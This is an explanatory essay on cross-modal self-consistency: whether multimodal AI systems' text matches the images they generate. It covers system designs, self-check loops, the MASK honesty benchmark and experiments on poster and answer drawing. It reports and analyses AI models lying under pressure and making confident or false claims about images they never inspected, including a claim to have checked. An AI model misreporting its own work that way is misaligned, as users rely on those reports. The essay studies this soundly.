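# Should multimodal models check that their own text matches their own images?

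## How one system comes to produce both text and images

Multimodal AI systems work with more than one kind of data, most often text and images. Many chatbots can read a picture that a user uploads, and many can also make one, so a single reply may contain a paragraph, an illustration and a sentence about the illustration. These parts can disagree, as when a chatbot writes "a rabbit with human ears" above a picture of an ordinary rabbit. This is a *mismatch*, where the text describes something in the image that the image does not show. Agreement between a system's text and its own images or video is called *cross-modal self-consistency*.

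How a mismatch between text and image arises depends on which of two main designs the system uses. In a *pipeline system*, a language model sends a written prompt to a separate image model and then replies to the user. A *unified multimodal model* is a single model that reads and produces both text and images. This section uses the request "Draw five people sitting at a table" to explain both designs, because anyone can check the reply by counting the people.

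### Pipeline systems

ChatGPT worked as a pipeline in 2023, when OpenAI connected it to the image model DALL-E 3. ChatGPT sent DALL-E 3 a prompt and displayed the resulting images in the chat, as the news site The Decoder described it. Users did not prompt the image model directly, a point that struck the programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*. For the five people at a table, the steps run like this:

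1. The language model reads the request and expands it into a prompt, say "Five friends of different ages share a meal at a round wooden table, evening light."
2. The image model receives the prompt and draws.
3. The software places the picture in the chat.
4. The language model writes a reply, such as "Here are five friends sharing a meal."

The language model's rewritten prompt already contains choices that the user never made. In OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, the sample request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf" doesn't specify which animal wears the scarf. The rewritten prompt gives it to the otter and adds a "warm, heartwarming style". Programmers can read the rewritten prompt in a separate field of the response, but someone using a finished app may never see it. A longer guide with the same title, as of September 2026, describes the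 same design, in which the language model GPT-6 Astra passes the task of drawing to an image model called gpt-image-2.5-sunburst.

These steps do not require the language model to receive the finished picture as input. If it does not, it writes "Here are five friends" from the request and the prompt alone, and it would write the same sentence whether the image model drew five people or four. Programmers who use OpenAI's interface can pass a finished image back into the conversation, so the builders of a pipeline system can include this step if they want to.

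### Unified multimodal models

The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a unified model into three parts. Encoders turn each kind of input into numbers, a shared backbone combines them, and decoders turn the result into text or pixels. The models differ mainly in how they make the image.

One method turns a picture into a sequence of *discrete tokens*, much as a sentence becomes a sequence of word pieces. An encoder replaces each small region of the picture with the number of an entry in a fixed codebook. The network predicts these numbers one after another, and a decoder turns the finished sequence back into pixels.

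The other method is *diffusion*. Developers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text, until a picture remains.

*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a pure token model that a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. The model can take in and produce text and images in any mixture. A variant applies diffusion to tokens. The network starts with every token in a sequence hidden and uncovers them over several rounds. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) gives the formulas for this variant.

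Many models combine a language model with diffusion, and *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing so. In "deep fusion", one network processes both text and images and uses diffusion to predict the image, as in the open model BAGEL. In "shallow fusion", a model that reads text and images computes internal vectors, which a small connecting network passes to a diffusion model that generates the image. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, call shallow fusion a "serial pipeline", and it does resemble a pipeline system. The practical difference is that an engineer can read the words a pipeline system sends between models, for example to check whether the prompt still included "five", but can't read the vectors in shallow fusion that way.

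Outsiders often cannot tell which design a commercial product uses. When OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in March 2025, it described the new generator as an autoregressive model (one that predicts its output piece by piece) built into ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard with the sketch "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". This hints at a mixed design, but a sketch inside a demonstration picture is weak evidence. Early in the rollout, ChatGPT also did not show users whether a picture came from the new generator or from DALL-E, as Willison (2025) complained.

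The order in which a model produces its output matters a good deal for mismatch. Zhao and colleagues write the probability of a sequence as a product, in which each piece depends on all the pieces before it:

p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Let *u* be the user's request, *a* the text before the picture, *y* the picture and *b* the text after it. For a unified model that produces them in this order, the same rule gives

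p(a, y, b | u) = p(a | u) · p(y | u, a) · p(b | u, a, y)

The system generates the opening text *a* before the picture *y*, so this text cannot depend on how the picture turns out, and a statement such as "I'll draw five people" is a prediction. The closing text *b* can depend on the picture because it is conditioned on *y*. In a pipeline system whose language model never receives the picture, the last factor becomes p(b | u, a).

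A unified model can be capable of describing its own picture correctly without its words and pictures drawing on the same knowledge. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) altered individual facts inside unified models, for 2,971 subjects in all, and tested whether the altered facts appeared in the models' text and images. The alteration took effect in up to about 92% of cases in text, but the best overall score for images that the models drew directly was 18.5%. Having the models recall the altered fact before drawing raised the image score by up to 18.6 percentage points. These results show that a single network can state a fact in text but fail to draw it. Because the changes were artificial, the figures are little guide to how often mismatches occur in ordinary use.

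### Where the text and the image can disagree

Making a reply involves text at several stages, and the request for five people can go wrong at each one.

Some models write a plan before they draw, and the picture can contradict it. The plan might put two people on each long side of a table and one at the head, while the picture shows an empty chair at the head. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case, in which a model is asked to draw a path through a maze that has no open route. The model writes in its reasoning that a wall blocks the way, and then draws the path through the wall. The software around a model can add to the problem, because some interfaces that Shi and colleagues tested always produce an image, even after the model has declined the task in its text.

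In a pipeline system, the language model writes a prompt for the image model, and either model can introduce an error. If a user asks for a picture of five friends at a table, the image model may draw four people even though the prompt specifies five. Or the language model may leave out the number and write "a group of friends at a table", in which case a picture of four people matches the prompt but not the user's request.

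The *accompanying claim* is what a system tells the user about an image it has just made. The plainest kind of mismatch is a claim such as "Here are five people at a table" above a picture of four. It is also the most likely to mislead, because the user reads the claim as a description of the picture. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published examples from ChatGPT with DALL-E 3 in which the text correctly reflected the user's request but the picture did not. A vaguer reply such as "Here is your picture" claims almost nothing, so it can hardly mismatch the image.

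Words can also appear inside the picture. Suppose a banner reading "Dinner for five" hangs over four diners. The image model drew both the banner and the diners, so the picture contradicts itself regardless of the text reply below it. In another of his examples, Marcus found that the system could not reliably put labels on the right parts of an object. OpenAI still lists precise text placement and clarity among the weaknesses of its image models.

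A video's narration can be wrong about what the video shows or when it shows it. The narrator may say "the fifth guest takes her seat" when only four people ever appear. Or the fifth guest may be standing at the door at that moment and sit down ten seconds later, so the words match the video but the timing is wrong. Tests made for still images will miss this timing error. Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* that video needs tests over time that image evaluation cannot supply.

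### Three comparisons that people confuse

"The picture is wrong" can mean that the image does not match the user's request or the system's own text, or that the image or the text is false about the world. A reply can pass any one of these three comparisons and fail another.

| Request | Picture | Text | Fits the request? | Fits the system's text? | True of the outside world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
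| Five people at a table | Four people | "Here are five people." | No | No | Nothing to check |
| Five people at a table | Four people | "I drew only four people. One is missing." | No | Yes | Nothing to check |
| Five people at a table | Five people | "Here are six people." | Yes | No | Nothing to check |
| The six permanent members of the UN Security Council at a table | Six delegates | "The six permanent members" | Yes | Yes | No, there are five |

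In the reply where the system admits its error, the user asked for five people and got four, so the picture fails the request. The accompanying text correctly states that the picture shows four people and that this is one too few, so the user can decide whether to ask for another. But if the system's plan or prompt called for five people, that earlier text still disagrees with the picture. Researchers will therefore record a mismatch if they compare the image with the plan, but not if they compare it with the accompanying text. When they report how often systems mismatch, they need to specify which text they used.

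The Security Council reply is a *consistent error* because its text and image agree with each other but are both wrong. Comparing them cannot reveal the error. To find it, someone has to know or look up how many permanent members the Council has.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's consistency separately from its accuracy. For each *atomic fact*, a single checkable statement about an image such as "the cup is red", it compares what the model draws from a written description of a scene with what the model answers about a photograph of that scene. Both scores are needed because models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. A model that gets 80% of the facts right in its drawings and 80% right in its answers could disagree with itself on anywhere from none of the facts, if it makes exactly the same errors in both, to 40% of them, if the errors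 never overlap.

### How a self-check works

A system can look for mismatches before the user sees the reply. In a *self-check*, the model that made the image also checks it. The language model in a pipeline system can do the same job. If it shares no weights with the image model, it counts as an *independent checker* of the picture, although it is still marking its own sentence. The basic loop has four steps:

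1. **Generate.** The system drafts the text and the image and holds both back.
2. **Look.** The software feeds the finished image to the model as input.
3. **Compare.** The model splits the text into atomic facts ("there are five people", "they are sitting", "they are at a table") and decides for each one whether the image shows it.
4. **Revise.** If every fact holds, the system keeps the reply. Otherwise it redraws the image or corrects the text, and may then check again.

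Suppose a user asks for a picture of five people and the first drawing has four. The system redraws and gets six. If its builders allow only two drawings, it has to change the text instead: "This picture shows six people, one more than you asked for." The text and image then agree, but the user still doesn't have a picture of five people. To serve the request, a check has to compare the image with the request as well as with the text.

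Marcus proposed something similar for the errors he had found, suggesting that the AI should look at its own output and check it against the prompt and the user's feedback. Zhao and colleagues point to Lavida-O, a research model that uses its ability to understand images to refine the ones it generates. The loop adds time. OpenAI says a complex prompt can take up to two minutes, so three drawings could take six minutes, plus the time for the checks.

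The check can also be wrong. Han and colleagues distinguish failures of compression, generation and evaluation: an encoder can discard a detail before drawing begins, a generator can omit something the prompt asked for, and an evaluator can miss the omission. A single model can also be better at drawing than at seeing, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues show that BAGEL understands a spatial viewpoint it fails to draw, while OmniGen, another unified model, draws details it then fails to recognise. A self-check could still help a model with BAGEL's weakness, because the model might detect an error in the image that it cannot repair and correct the text instead. A model with OmniGen's weakness might discard a correct image or change a true sentence.

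## Is a mismatch between text and image a form of dishonesty?

Most mismatches are false statements but not lies. If a chatbot writes "Here are five people" above a picture of four, the sentence is false. Whether it is also dishonest depends on what information the system had about the picture when it wrote the sentence, and on whether the system gave the user the impression that it had looked at the picture.

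### Truthfulness, honesty and consistency

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of how to get AI systems to report what they know, calls a statement *truthful* if it matches the facts and *honest* if it matches the speaker's own beliefs. Consistency between text and image is different from both, since a system's text and image can match while conveying something false, or something the system doesn't believe.

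The three can differ when a user asks for a drawing of a spider and a sentence on how many legs spiders have. Real spiders have eight legs.

| The model's belief | Text | Picture | Truthful text? | Honest text? | Text and picture consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six legs | "Spiders have eight legs." | Six legs | Yes | No | No |
| Six legs | "Spiders have six legs." | Eight legs | No | Yes | No |
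| Eight legs | "Spiders have six legs." | Six legs | No | No | Yes |

A model could write the true but insincere sentence if it were instructed to contradict its own view. The sincere mistake could happen if a language model has a false belief about how many legs spiders have, while the image model paired with it draws eight because it learned from thousands of spider photographs. A user who wants material for a hoax could get a text and a picture that match but are both wrong, from a model that gives the right number when asked plainly.

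A sentence about the picture itself is true exactly when it matches the picture, so any mismatch makes it false. "This drawing shows eight legs," for example, is false if the drawing shows six. Deciding whether such a sentence is also dishonest requires some account of what the system believes.

### How researchers test honesty apart from accuracy

A test of honesty needs a way to find out what a model believes, or it will simply reward models for knowing more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built such a test from 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The procedure has three steps:

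1. The researchers put the model under pressure, with a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. It might have to write a press statement that would read better with the wrong figure.
2. They ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, to elicit its belief. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions, to see whether the answer holds up.
3. A language model works out which answer each response gives, and ordinary code compares the answers.

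A model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. If its belief differs from the truth, the model is inaccurate, which is a different failing. Dodging the question or giving inconsistent neutral answers does not count as lying. The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie.

Among ten prominent models, lie rates ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those rates are out of date, since the models are from early 2025 or before, but the relation between honesty and accuracy is of more lasting interest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Using accuracy to measure honesty would therefore have made the models trained with more computing power look more honest, when they tended to be less so.

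The method has two weaknesses. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic pipeline's labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time. Lying also requires intending that someone accept the falsehood, and Ren and colleagues don't test for that intention. They assume it because they write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly deceive somebody.

### What a model could believe about its own picture

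The procedure applies fairly directly to generated pictures. In the earlier example, the picture shows four people and the model's reply is "Here are five people." A researcher could ask the model several times, in neutral terms, how many people the picture shows. If the model can see the picture and keeps answering "four", its original reply contradicted its belief and looks like a lie. If it keeps answering "five", it has misperceived the picture and is honest but inaccurate. In a pipeline system, a language model that never received the picture might answer that it cannot tell. Under MASK's rules, it then has no belief about the number of people, so its original reply cannot be a lie.

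However, the answer "four" shows what the model can work out when somebody asks, which may be more than it had worked out when it wrote the reply. Similarly, a person might glance at a group photo, say "all five of us", and then count only four.

Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty deals more exactly with the language model that hasn't seen the picture. Let *Y* be the fact in question and *o* everything the system has observed. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if

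Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible answer *ŷ*,

where the probabilities are the system's own. In other words, the honest answer is the system's best guess. Suppose the language model has seen only its own prompt, and expects the image model to draw the requested five people 70% of the time. "Five" is then its honest answer, and stays honest when the picture turns out to show four.

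That seems too lenient. A user who reads "Here are five people" can't tell that there is a 30% chance the sentence is wrong, and the definition depends only on which answer the system picks, not on how confidently it speaks. Friedl and colleagues also assume that a system is never mistaken about what it observes, so their framework doesn't cover a model that receives the picture and miscounts.

Unified multimodal models raise a harder problem, because their text and images can use different information. In the editing study described earlier, researchers altered facts inside such models, and the new facts usually appeared in the text but seldom in the images. If a model writes that spiders have eight legs but draws one with six, it is unclear which number the model believes.

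The model may believe neither its text nor its image. Ren and colleagues expect a belief to guide a model's behaviour across situations. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller there when asked for directions to the capital. A model that writes that there are eight of something but draws six fails that sort of test. But a bad drawing may only show a lack of skill. Many people who know how a bicycle works can't draw one, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about bicycles.

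A better approach is to show the model its own drawing and ask whether it is right. If the answer is that the spider is two legs short, the model believes spiders have eight legs but failed to draw them all. If the answer is that the drawing is right, the model may have miscounted or may have no firm belief, and asking it to count the legs would help to tell which. The model's belief about the drawing also matters most for judging an accompanying claim, because the claim is about the finished picture and not about spiders in general.

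### Why a mismatch might count as dishonest

Readers normally take "Here is the image you asked for" as an assertion. Many philosophers hold that to assert something is to present it as something one knows, which is why "How do you know?" is always a fair reply. A language model that never received the picture can answer at best that it requested that image from the image model, which is a poor answer.

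In the essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a failure of honesty that is different from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether the words are true. A pipeline system that doesn't check its images fits this description in one respect, because it would write "Here are five people" whatever the image showed.

A language model that receives no picture can't check whether its sentence about the picture is true, so the comparison with Frankfurt's bullshitter, who could find out the truth and doesn't bother, is weaker than it first appears. The engineers who built the system could have given the model the picture, so if anyone was indifferent to the truth of the sentence, it was probably them.

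A shop assistant who hands over a sealed box and says "Here are your five glasses" is wrong if the supplier packed only four, but nobody would call it a lie. If the assistant says "I've counted them, and all five are there" without having counted, that is a false report of the assistant's own actions, about which the assistant can hardly be mistaken. A system that has received no picture makes the same kind of statement when it says "I've checked the picture and all five people are in it." If the model also admits, under neutral questioning, that it never received a picture, its claim to have checked is a lie by MASK's standard. This is the strongest case for calling a mismatch dishonest, and it depends more on the claim to have looked than on the number of people.

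### Why it might not

A model can check its image and still describe it incorrectly. OmniGen, which the previous section described as drawing details it then fails to recognise, could sincerely give a false description of its own picture. Calling that dishonest would blur the distinction MASK draws between dishonesty and inaccuracy. It would also point engineers towards the wrong repair, because a model that can't count needs better vision.

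The sentence may also claim less than it seems to. "Here are five friends sharing a meal" can be a label that repeats the user's request, much as a waiter says "the salmon" while putting down a plate. This defence works only for short, formulaic replies. If the reply adds details that the user never requested, such as "the woman on the left is laughing", the user can only read them as a description of the picture.

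Someone who draws a cartoon of a dragon in a bath isn't claiming that dragons exist. Ren and colleagues leave obviously fictional settings out of their benchmark for this reason. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, contains a similar exemption. In one of its examples, a user wants invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the model may supply them because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

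The exemption for fiction covers what an image depicts, but not what the model says about the image it made. "I gave the dragon three heads, as you asked" is a factual claim about a drawing, and a user who wanted three heads for a birthday card can rely on it and be disappointed if it is false. Similarly, a border of leaves around an invitation is not a factual claim, but the model makes one when it tells the user that "the border uses your school colours".

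### Whether a picture can lie

The arguments above assume that the text makes claims and the picture is only what the text describes. If pictures can make claims too, the picture might be the dishonest part of a mismatched reply.

*How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) discusses an edited photo that the British newspaper *The Mirror* printed on its front page in August 1997. The photo showed Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed about to kiss, but in the original Fayed was facing a different way. Under prominent definitions, a liar has to *say* something they believe to be false. If saying something requires words, the edited photo misled readers but was not a lie.

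The essay defends the opposite view with a test of deniability. Someone who is asked whether they are going to a party and replies "I have to work late" can later insist, correctly if pedantically, that they never said they weren't going. *The Mirror* could not make a similar denial, because printing the photo committed it to the claim that the two were about to kiss. On this account, people lie when they intentionally commit themselves, through communication in any medium, to something they believe is false. A photo can also mislead without being a lie, since a genuine shot of two people facing each other might suggest a conversation that never took place.

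Critics of the deniability test call it slippery, because someone who sends a doctored photo can always claim they were only passing it on. They say instead that a lie conveys its false content explicitly, whereas a misleading statement only implies it. This rule, too, allows for lying with pictures, since a picture shows some things outright and only suggests others. The two camps mostly agree that *The Mirror*'s photo was a lie but disagree about why.

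In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023) asked 623 people to judge cases of insincere communication in words and in pictures, and found that everyday use of the word "lie" extends to pictures. This gives some support to the view that people can lie with pictures, because theorists on both sides of that debate agree that a definition of lying should fit how people use the word.

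Lewerentz and Viebahn, in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, argue that people can also use accurate, unedited pictures to assert falsehoods. A hotel might advertise itself with a genuine photograph of another hotel's pool, for example. The claim someone makes with a picture therefore depends on how they present it. Batori (2015) describes a theory in which producing and presenting a picture can have the force of a speech act in the right context, and counts the picture's title as part of that context.

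Much like a title, the text accompanying an image in a chatbot's reply helps determine whether the image makes a factual claim. A drawing of a heart under the words "The four chambers of the human heart" makes a claim about anatomy, but the same drawing on a Valentine's card does not.

When text and image disagree, either may be at fault. Suppose a company's sales rose, and a model's reply reports the rise but includes a chart showing a fall. The text is true and the chart is a false assertion, so changing the text to match the chart would remove the mismatch but leave the user worse informed. The chart is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so a model that merely draws badly has not lied in either the text or the chart.

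### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the new version as reorganised around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The word "does" covers a model's reports on its own work, including what it says about a picture it has just made.

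The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The more detailed 2025 wording is therefore probably still a fair guide to the company's thinking. The 2025 rule against lying covers intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. A language model does neither when it writes "Here are five people" about a picture it has never seen.

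But OpenAI also asked its models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where a reasonable user might be surprised. Many users would be surprised to learn that a chatbot hasn't seen the picture it is describing, so a confident description goes against this duty even if it isn't a lie. OpenAI separately told models to be explicit when they cannot fulfil an instruction, which would cover a system that has redrawn the table twice and still has the wrong number of guests.

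The 2025 text mentions image generation as an example of what a model can do with a tool, but none of the worked examples under its rule against lying involves a picture. Applying that rule to mismatches between text and image is therefore an inference from general principles.

### Four norms for checking

If a mismatch is often a failure to look, then the practical question is when a system ought to look. There are four plausible norms:

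- Always check every picture against the text and the request before the user sees it.
- Check before making any accompanying claim, but allow an unchecked picture to go out without one.
- Make no claim about an unseen image. The system doesn't have to check anything, but if it has not received the picture it may only report what it asked for.
- Leave checking to an independent checker.

They give different results for a cartoon of a dragon in a bath, a labelled diagram of the heart, and a bar chart of a company's quarterly sales.

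| Norm | Cartoon | Anatomy diagram | Sales chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | Adds a wait for little benefit | Can catch a missing label, and a misplaced one if the model knows the anatomy | Can catch a wrong bar if the model reads bar heights well |
| Check before any accompanying claim | "Here's your dragon" needs only a glance | Checks a description of the chambers, but not a diagram sent without comment | Checks "sales peaked in autumn", but not a chart sent without comment |
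| No claim about an unseen image | "I asked for a dragon in a bath" is enough | The user gets an unverified diagram, at best with a warning | The user has to compare the bars with the figures |
| Independent checker | Adds a wait and a second model for little benefit | May know anatomy that the drawing model lacks | Can compare the bars with the figures, if it receives the figures |

The drawbacks of checking depend heavily on how accurate the checker is. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real mismatches that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags. In an invented example, a checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% examines 1,000 pictures, of which 100 don't match their text. It flags 80 real mismatches and 90 correct pictures, so more than half of its alarms are false, and it misses 20 mismatches.

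If the system redraws each flagged picture once, and each drawing takes two minutes, which OpenAI gives as the upper end for complex prompts, the redrawing adds 340 minutes in total, or an average of about 20 seconds per picture. But 830 users wait only for the check, while 170 wait two more minutes, most of them needlessly. The company also pays for 1,000 checks and 170 extra drawings. If the original picture was fine, its replacement may be worse.

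Checking an image only when the accompanying text makes a specific claim about it takes less computation. If 200 of the 1,000 replies make such a claim, and the error rates stay the same, the system runs 200 checks and makes 34 extra drawings. But a model can avoid the check by saying less, so developers who train a model under this norm might end up with one that answers every request with a generic line such as "Here is your picture."

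Banning a model from making claims about images it hasn't seen adds almost no delay or computation, and it produces no false alarms because nothing gets checked. Users must check the image themselves or go without a check. An independent checker requires running a second model, and it can't start until the image is finished, so it saves no time over a self-check. It may detect errors that the drawing model misses, though two models trained on similar data can still make the same mistake.

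The dispute over whether pictures can lie matters here because both of the less demanding norms apply only to text, which makes sense if only words can be used to make claims. If a diagram of the heart is an assertion about hearts, then a model that sends one without comment is still making a claim. A medical student will learn a wrong label from the diagram just as easily without accompanying text.

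It seems reasonable to treat the ban on claims about unseen images as a minimum for every system, since it is easy to apply and rules out the least defensible claims. For a cartoon, it is probably enough. People rely on diagrams and charts for information, so those deserve a real check, preferably against the facts as well as the text. For the sales chart, an even simpler solution is to have ordinary plotting software draw the bars from the figures.

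### What tests of multimodal honesty have measured

Research on honesty in multimodal models has mostly concerned images the models didn't make. *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted a model as honest if it admitted uncertainty, didn't invent things, and corrected users who were wrong. Some of the images came from generators such as DALL-E 3, but the models being tested only had to answer questions about them.

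The largest effort of this kind, *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), tested 28 models on 12,158 questions about 2,334 images. Nobody could answer the questions reliably from the image alone. Some require outside knowledge, such as why a herd of elephants has gathered by the water. Others assume something false about the scene, ask for a subjective judgement, or refer vaguely to "the thing". *MoHoBench* therefore measured honesty as the refusal rate, the share of questions that a model declined to answer or met with an expression of uncertainty. The average rate was 21.3%.

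That figure makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers tested their candidate questions on five strong models and kept only those that at least three attempted to answer. They also count it as honest to decline a question about whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings, though offering an opinion on that is hardly deceptive. Such subjective and philosophical questions make up about a third of the set.

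Refusal rate is an incomplete measure of honesty because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by also grading how well a model explains its refusals and how helpful its responses are. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct refused most often, at 55.3%, and came last on both other scores. The norm against making claims about unseen images carries the same risk, since a system can satisfy it by never telling the user anything.

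The logic of *MoHoBench* applies to generated images that the language model never receives as input. "How many people are in the picture you just made?" is then an unanswerable visual question, and the honest response is to admit that the model can't answer it. If the model does receive the picture, the question has a definite answer, and a refusal rate is no longer the right measure. A researcher would have to let each model draw the picture, then compare what the model says about it with what it shows.

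## Experiments that ask for the same content in words and in pictures

Most controlled experiments ask a model for the same content, such as a film poster or the answer to a quiz question, once in words and once as a picture. They don't test the claims a model makes alongside its images. If the model gets the content right in one form and wrong in the other, its words and pictures don't draw on the same information, which is one way mismatches can arise. How much such an experiment reveals about honesty depends on what the model can see while it writes and what the researchers compare its words with.

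### Film posters and invented faces

Some models can draw things that they can't describe. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) names this after aphasia, the loss of language caused by brain damage, and demonstrates it with nine famous film posters. In August 2025 the researchers had ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, draw each poster from memory. They had it describe the same poster from memory in a separate conversation, so it could see neither the original nor its own drawing while it wrote.

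To grade the results, another language model compared each drawing and each description with the real poster and listed requirements. On the poster for the second Harry Potter film, for instance, Harry should hold the Sword of Gryffindor and Dobby the elf's face should be at the lower left. The researchers then checked the lists by hand. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements on average and the drawings about 6%. ChatGPT's description of the Harry Potter poster gave Harry a lit wand and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear on the real poster.

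Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the lists. Whenever a drawing or a description contained an invented character or object, they added a requirement that it be absent. Only the descriptions contained such inventions, so they were almost certain to fail these requirements and the drawings to pass them. In the one grading run that Aerni and colleagues print in full, the descriptions failed 20 of these 21 requirements. The finding holds without them, since the descriptions still failed 43 of the other 122 requirements (35%), about seven times as many as the drawings, which failed 6 (5%).

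This finding covers only one product and one kind of image. Aerni and colleagues dropped the Gemini and Grok image generators because neither could reproduce the posters, and when ChatGPT drew several versions of a poster, they kept the closest one. Posters are also a favourable case for drawing. As the researchers point out, a website is more likely to show a film's title next to its poster than next to a detailed description of the poster, so a model gets far more training in drawing a poster from the title than in describing it.

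Another difficulty is that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how ChatGPT made its pictures. If a separate image model had memorised the posters, the language model might never have had the information, which would explain its poor descriptions. Aerni and colleagues think a shared representation is more likely because ChatGPT could edit a picture accurately over several messages, but that evidence is indirect.

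They therefore repeated the test on two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, where they could control what the models learned. They made 600 portraits of people who don't exist, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories, and gave each person a name, such as Halsey Welson. They then trained the models to draw each portrait from the person's name. This training changed only the language-model part of the network, so whatever the models learned about Halsey Welson's face had to be stored there.

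The models learned to draw the faces accurately. But when the researchers asked them multiple-choice questions about the same people's eyes, hair and accessories, they were only about a third as accurate, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing. Multiple choice should have made the written half easier. The result is less certain for Harmon than for Janus-Pro, because Harmon often wrote garbled answers, which the researchers discarded.

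A model might pass the drawing half by storing 600 pictures, without learning anything about eyes or hair. To rule this out, Aerni and colleagues ran another experiment with 840 simple images, each showing a shape in one corner of a patterned background. They invented a word for every shape, corner, colour and pattern ("pectatinul" was a colour), and held back a fifth of the combinations from training. Both models drew the unfamiliar combinations well, so they had learned what the words meant, at least for drawing. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right corner about 97% of the time, but it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing when asked in writing which corner a word stood for.

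These models were trained only to produce a picture from a name, not to answer questions about the names. Aerni and colleagues compare the result to the "reversal curse", in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". The editing study described earlier found a similar failure in the opposite direction. When researchers altered facts in a model's text, the changes seldom appeared in its images. Teaching a model something in one medium evidently does little to teach it the same thing in the other.

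A model that guesses at Halsey Welson's eye colour probably has no settled belief about it to hide, so this doesn't look much like concealment. But the experiments do cast doubt on any description that a model writes without the picture in view. ChatGPT's poster descriptions were detailed and fluent, and its drawings were excellent, but a reader who used the descriptions to predict the drawings would have been wrong about a third of the details. Telling ChatGPT to visualise the poster before describing it didn't solve the problem. Aerni and colleagues suspect that models will need to produce an actual image as part of their reasoning and then look at it.

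### Answers written or drawn as images

Posters test memory, but Jiang and colleagues tested reasoning with VGUBench, a benchmark of 2,164 questions from nine existing text-only tests of subjects such as school science, common sense, mathematics and programming. Each model answers every question first in text and then in an image that shows the answer in white letters on black. As a control, the model also receives the correct answer and only has to write it in an image. A *multimodal judge*, a model that reads images and grades another model's output, scores all three results.

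| Model | Correctness of answers in text (%) | Correctness of answers in images (%) | Correctness when copying given text into an image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| UniLIP | 84.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| BLIP3-o | 83.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Janus-Pro | 56.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-Image | Not tested | 6.5 | 48.4 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to carry the meaning of their answers over into images, and that poor lettering isn't the main cause of the collapse. Their argument rests on correlations. If lettering were the obstacle, a model should answer best in images on the questions whose answers it can copy well. For BAGEL, the correlation between the answering and copying scores was 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

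That argument is weak, because a correlation can only show up if both scores vary. BAGEL's answers in images were almost all wrong, so those scores varied too little to correlate much with its ability to copy text. Janus-Pro scored close to zero on both tasks. Across all ten models together, the correlation was 0.26, which is modest but not negligible, though some of it may reflect differences between models.

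The raw scores are better evidence for the conclusion than the correlations are. Suppose BAGEL first worked out an answer, which it got right 77% of the time, and then copied it into an image, which it did correctly 11% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, about 9% of its image answers should have been right, but only 0.2% were. Qwen-Image, an image generator with no text score in this study, could copy about half of the answers but produce few of them itself, so something besides lettering went wrong in both models.

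Jiang and colleagues looked at four images that the judge had marked as fairly correct but incomplete, and in all four the model had copied out the question without answering it. Image generators learn to depict their prompts, so the model may have drawn the question simply because it was the prompt. This need not mean that the model's knowledge is split in two. Janus-Pro could hardly copy a given answer at all, so for that model the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

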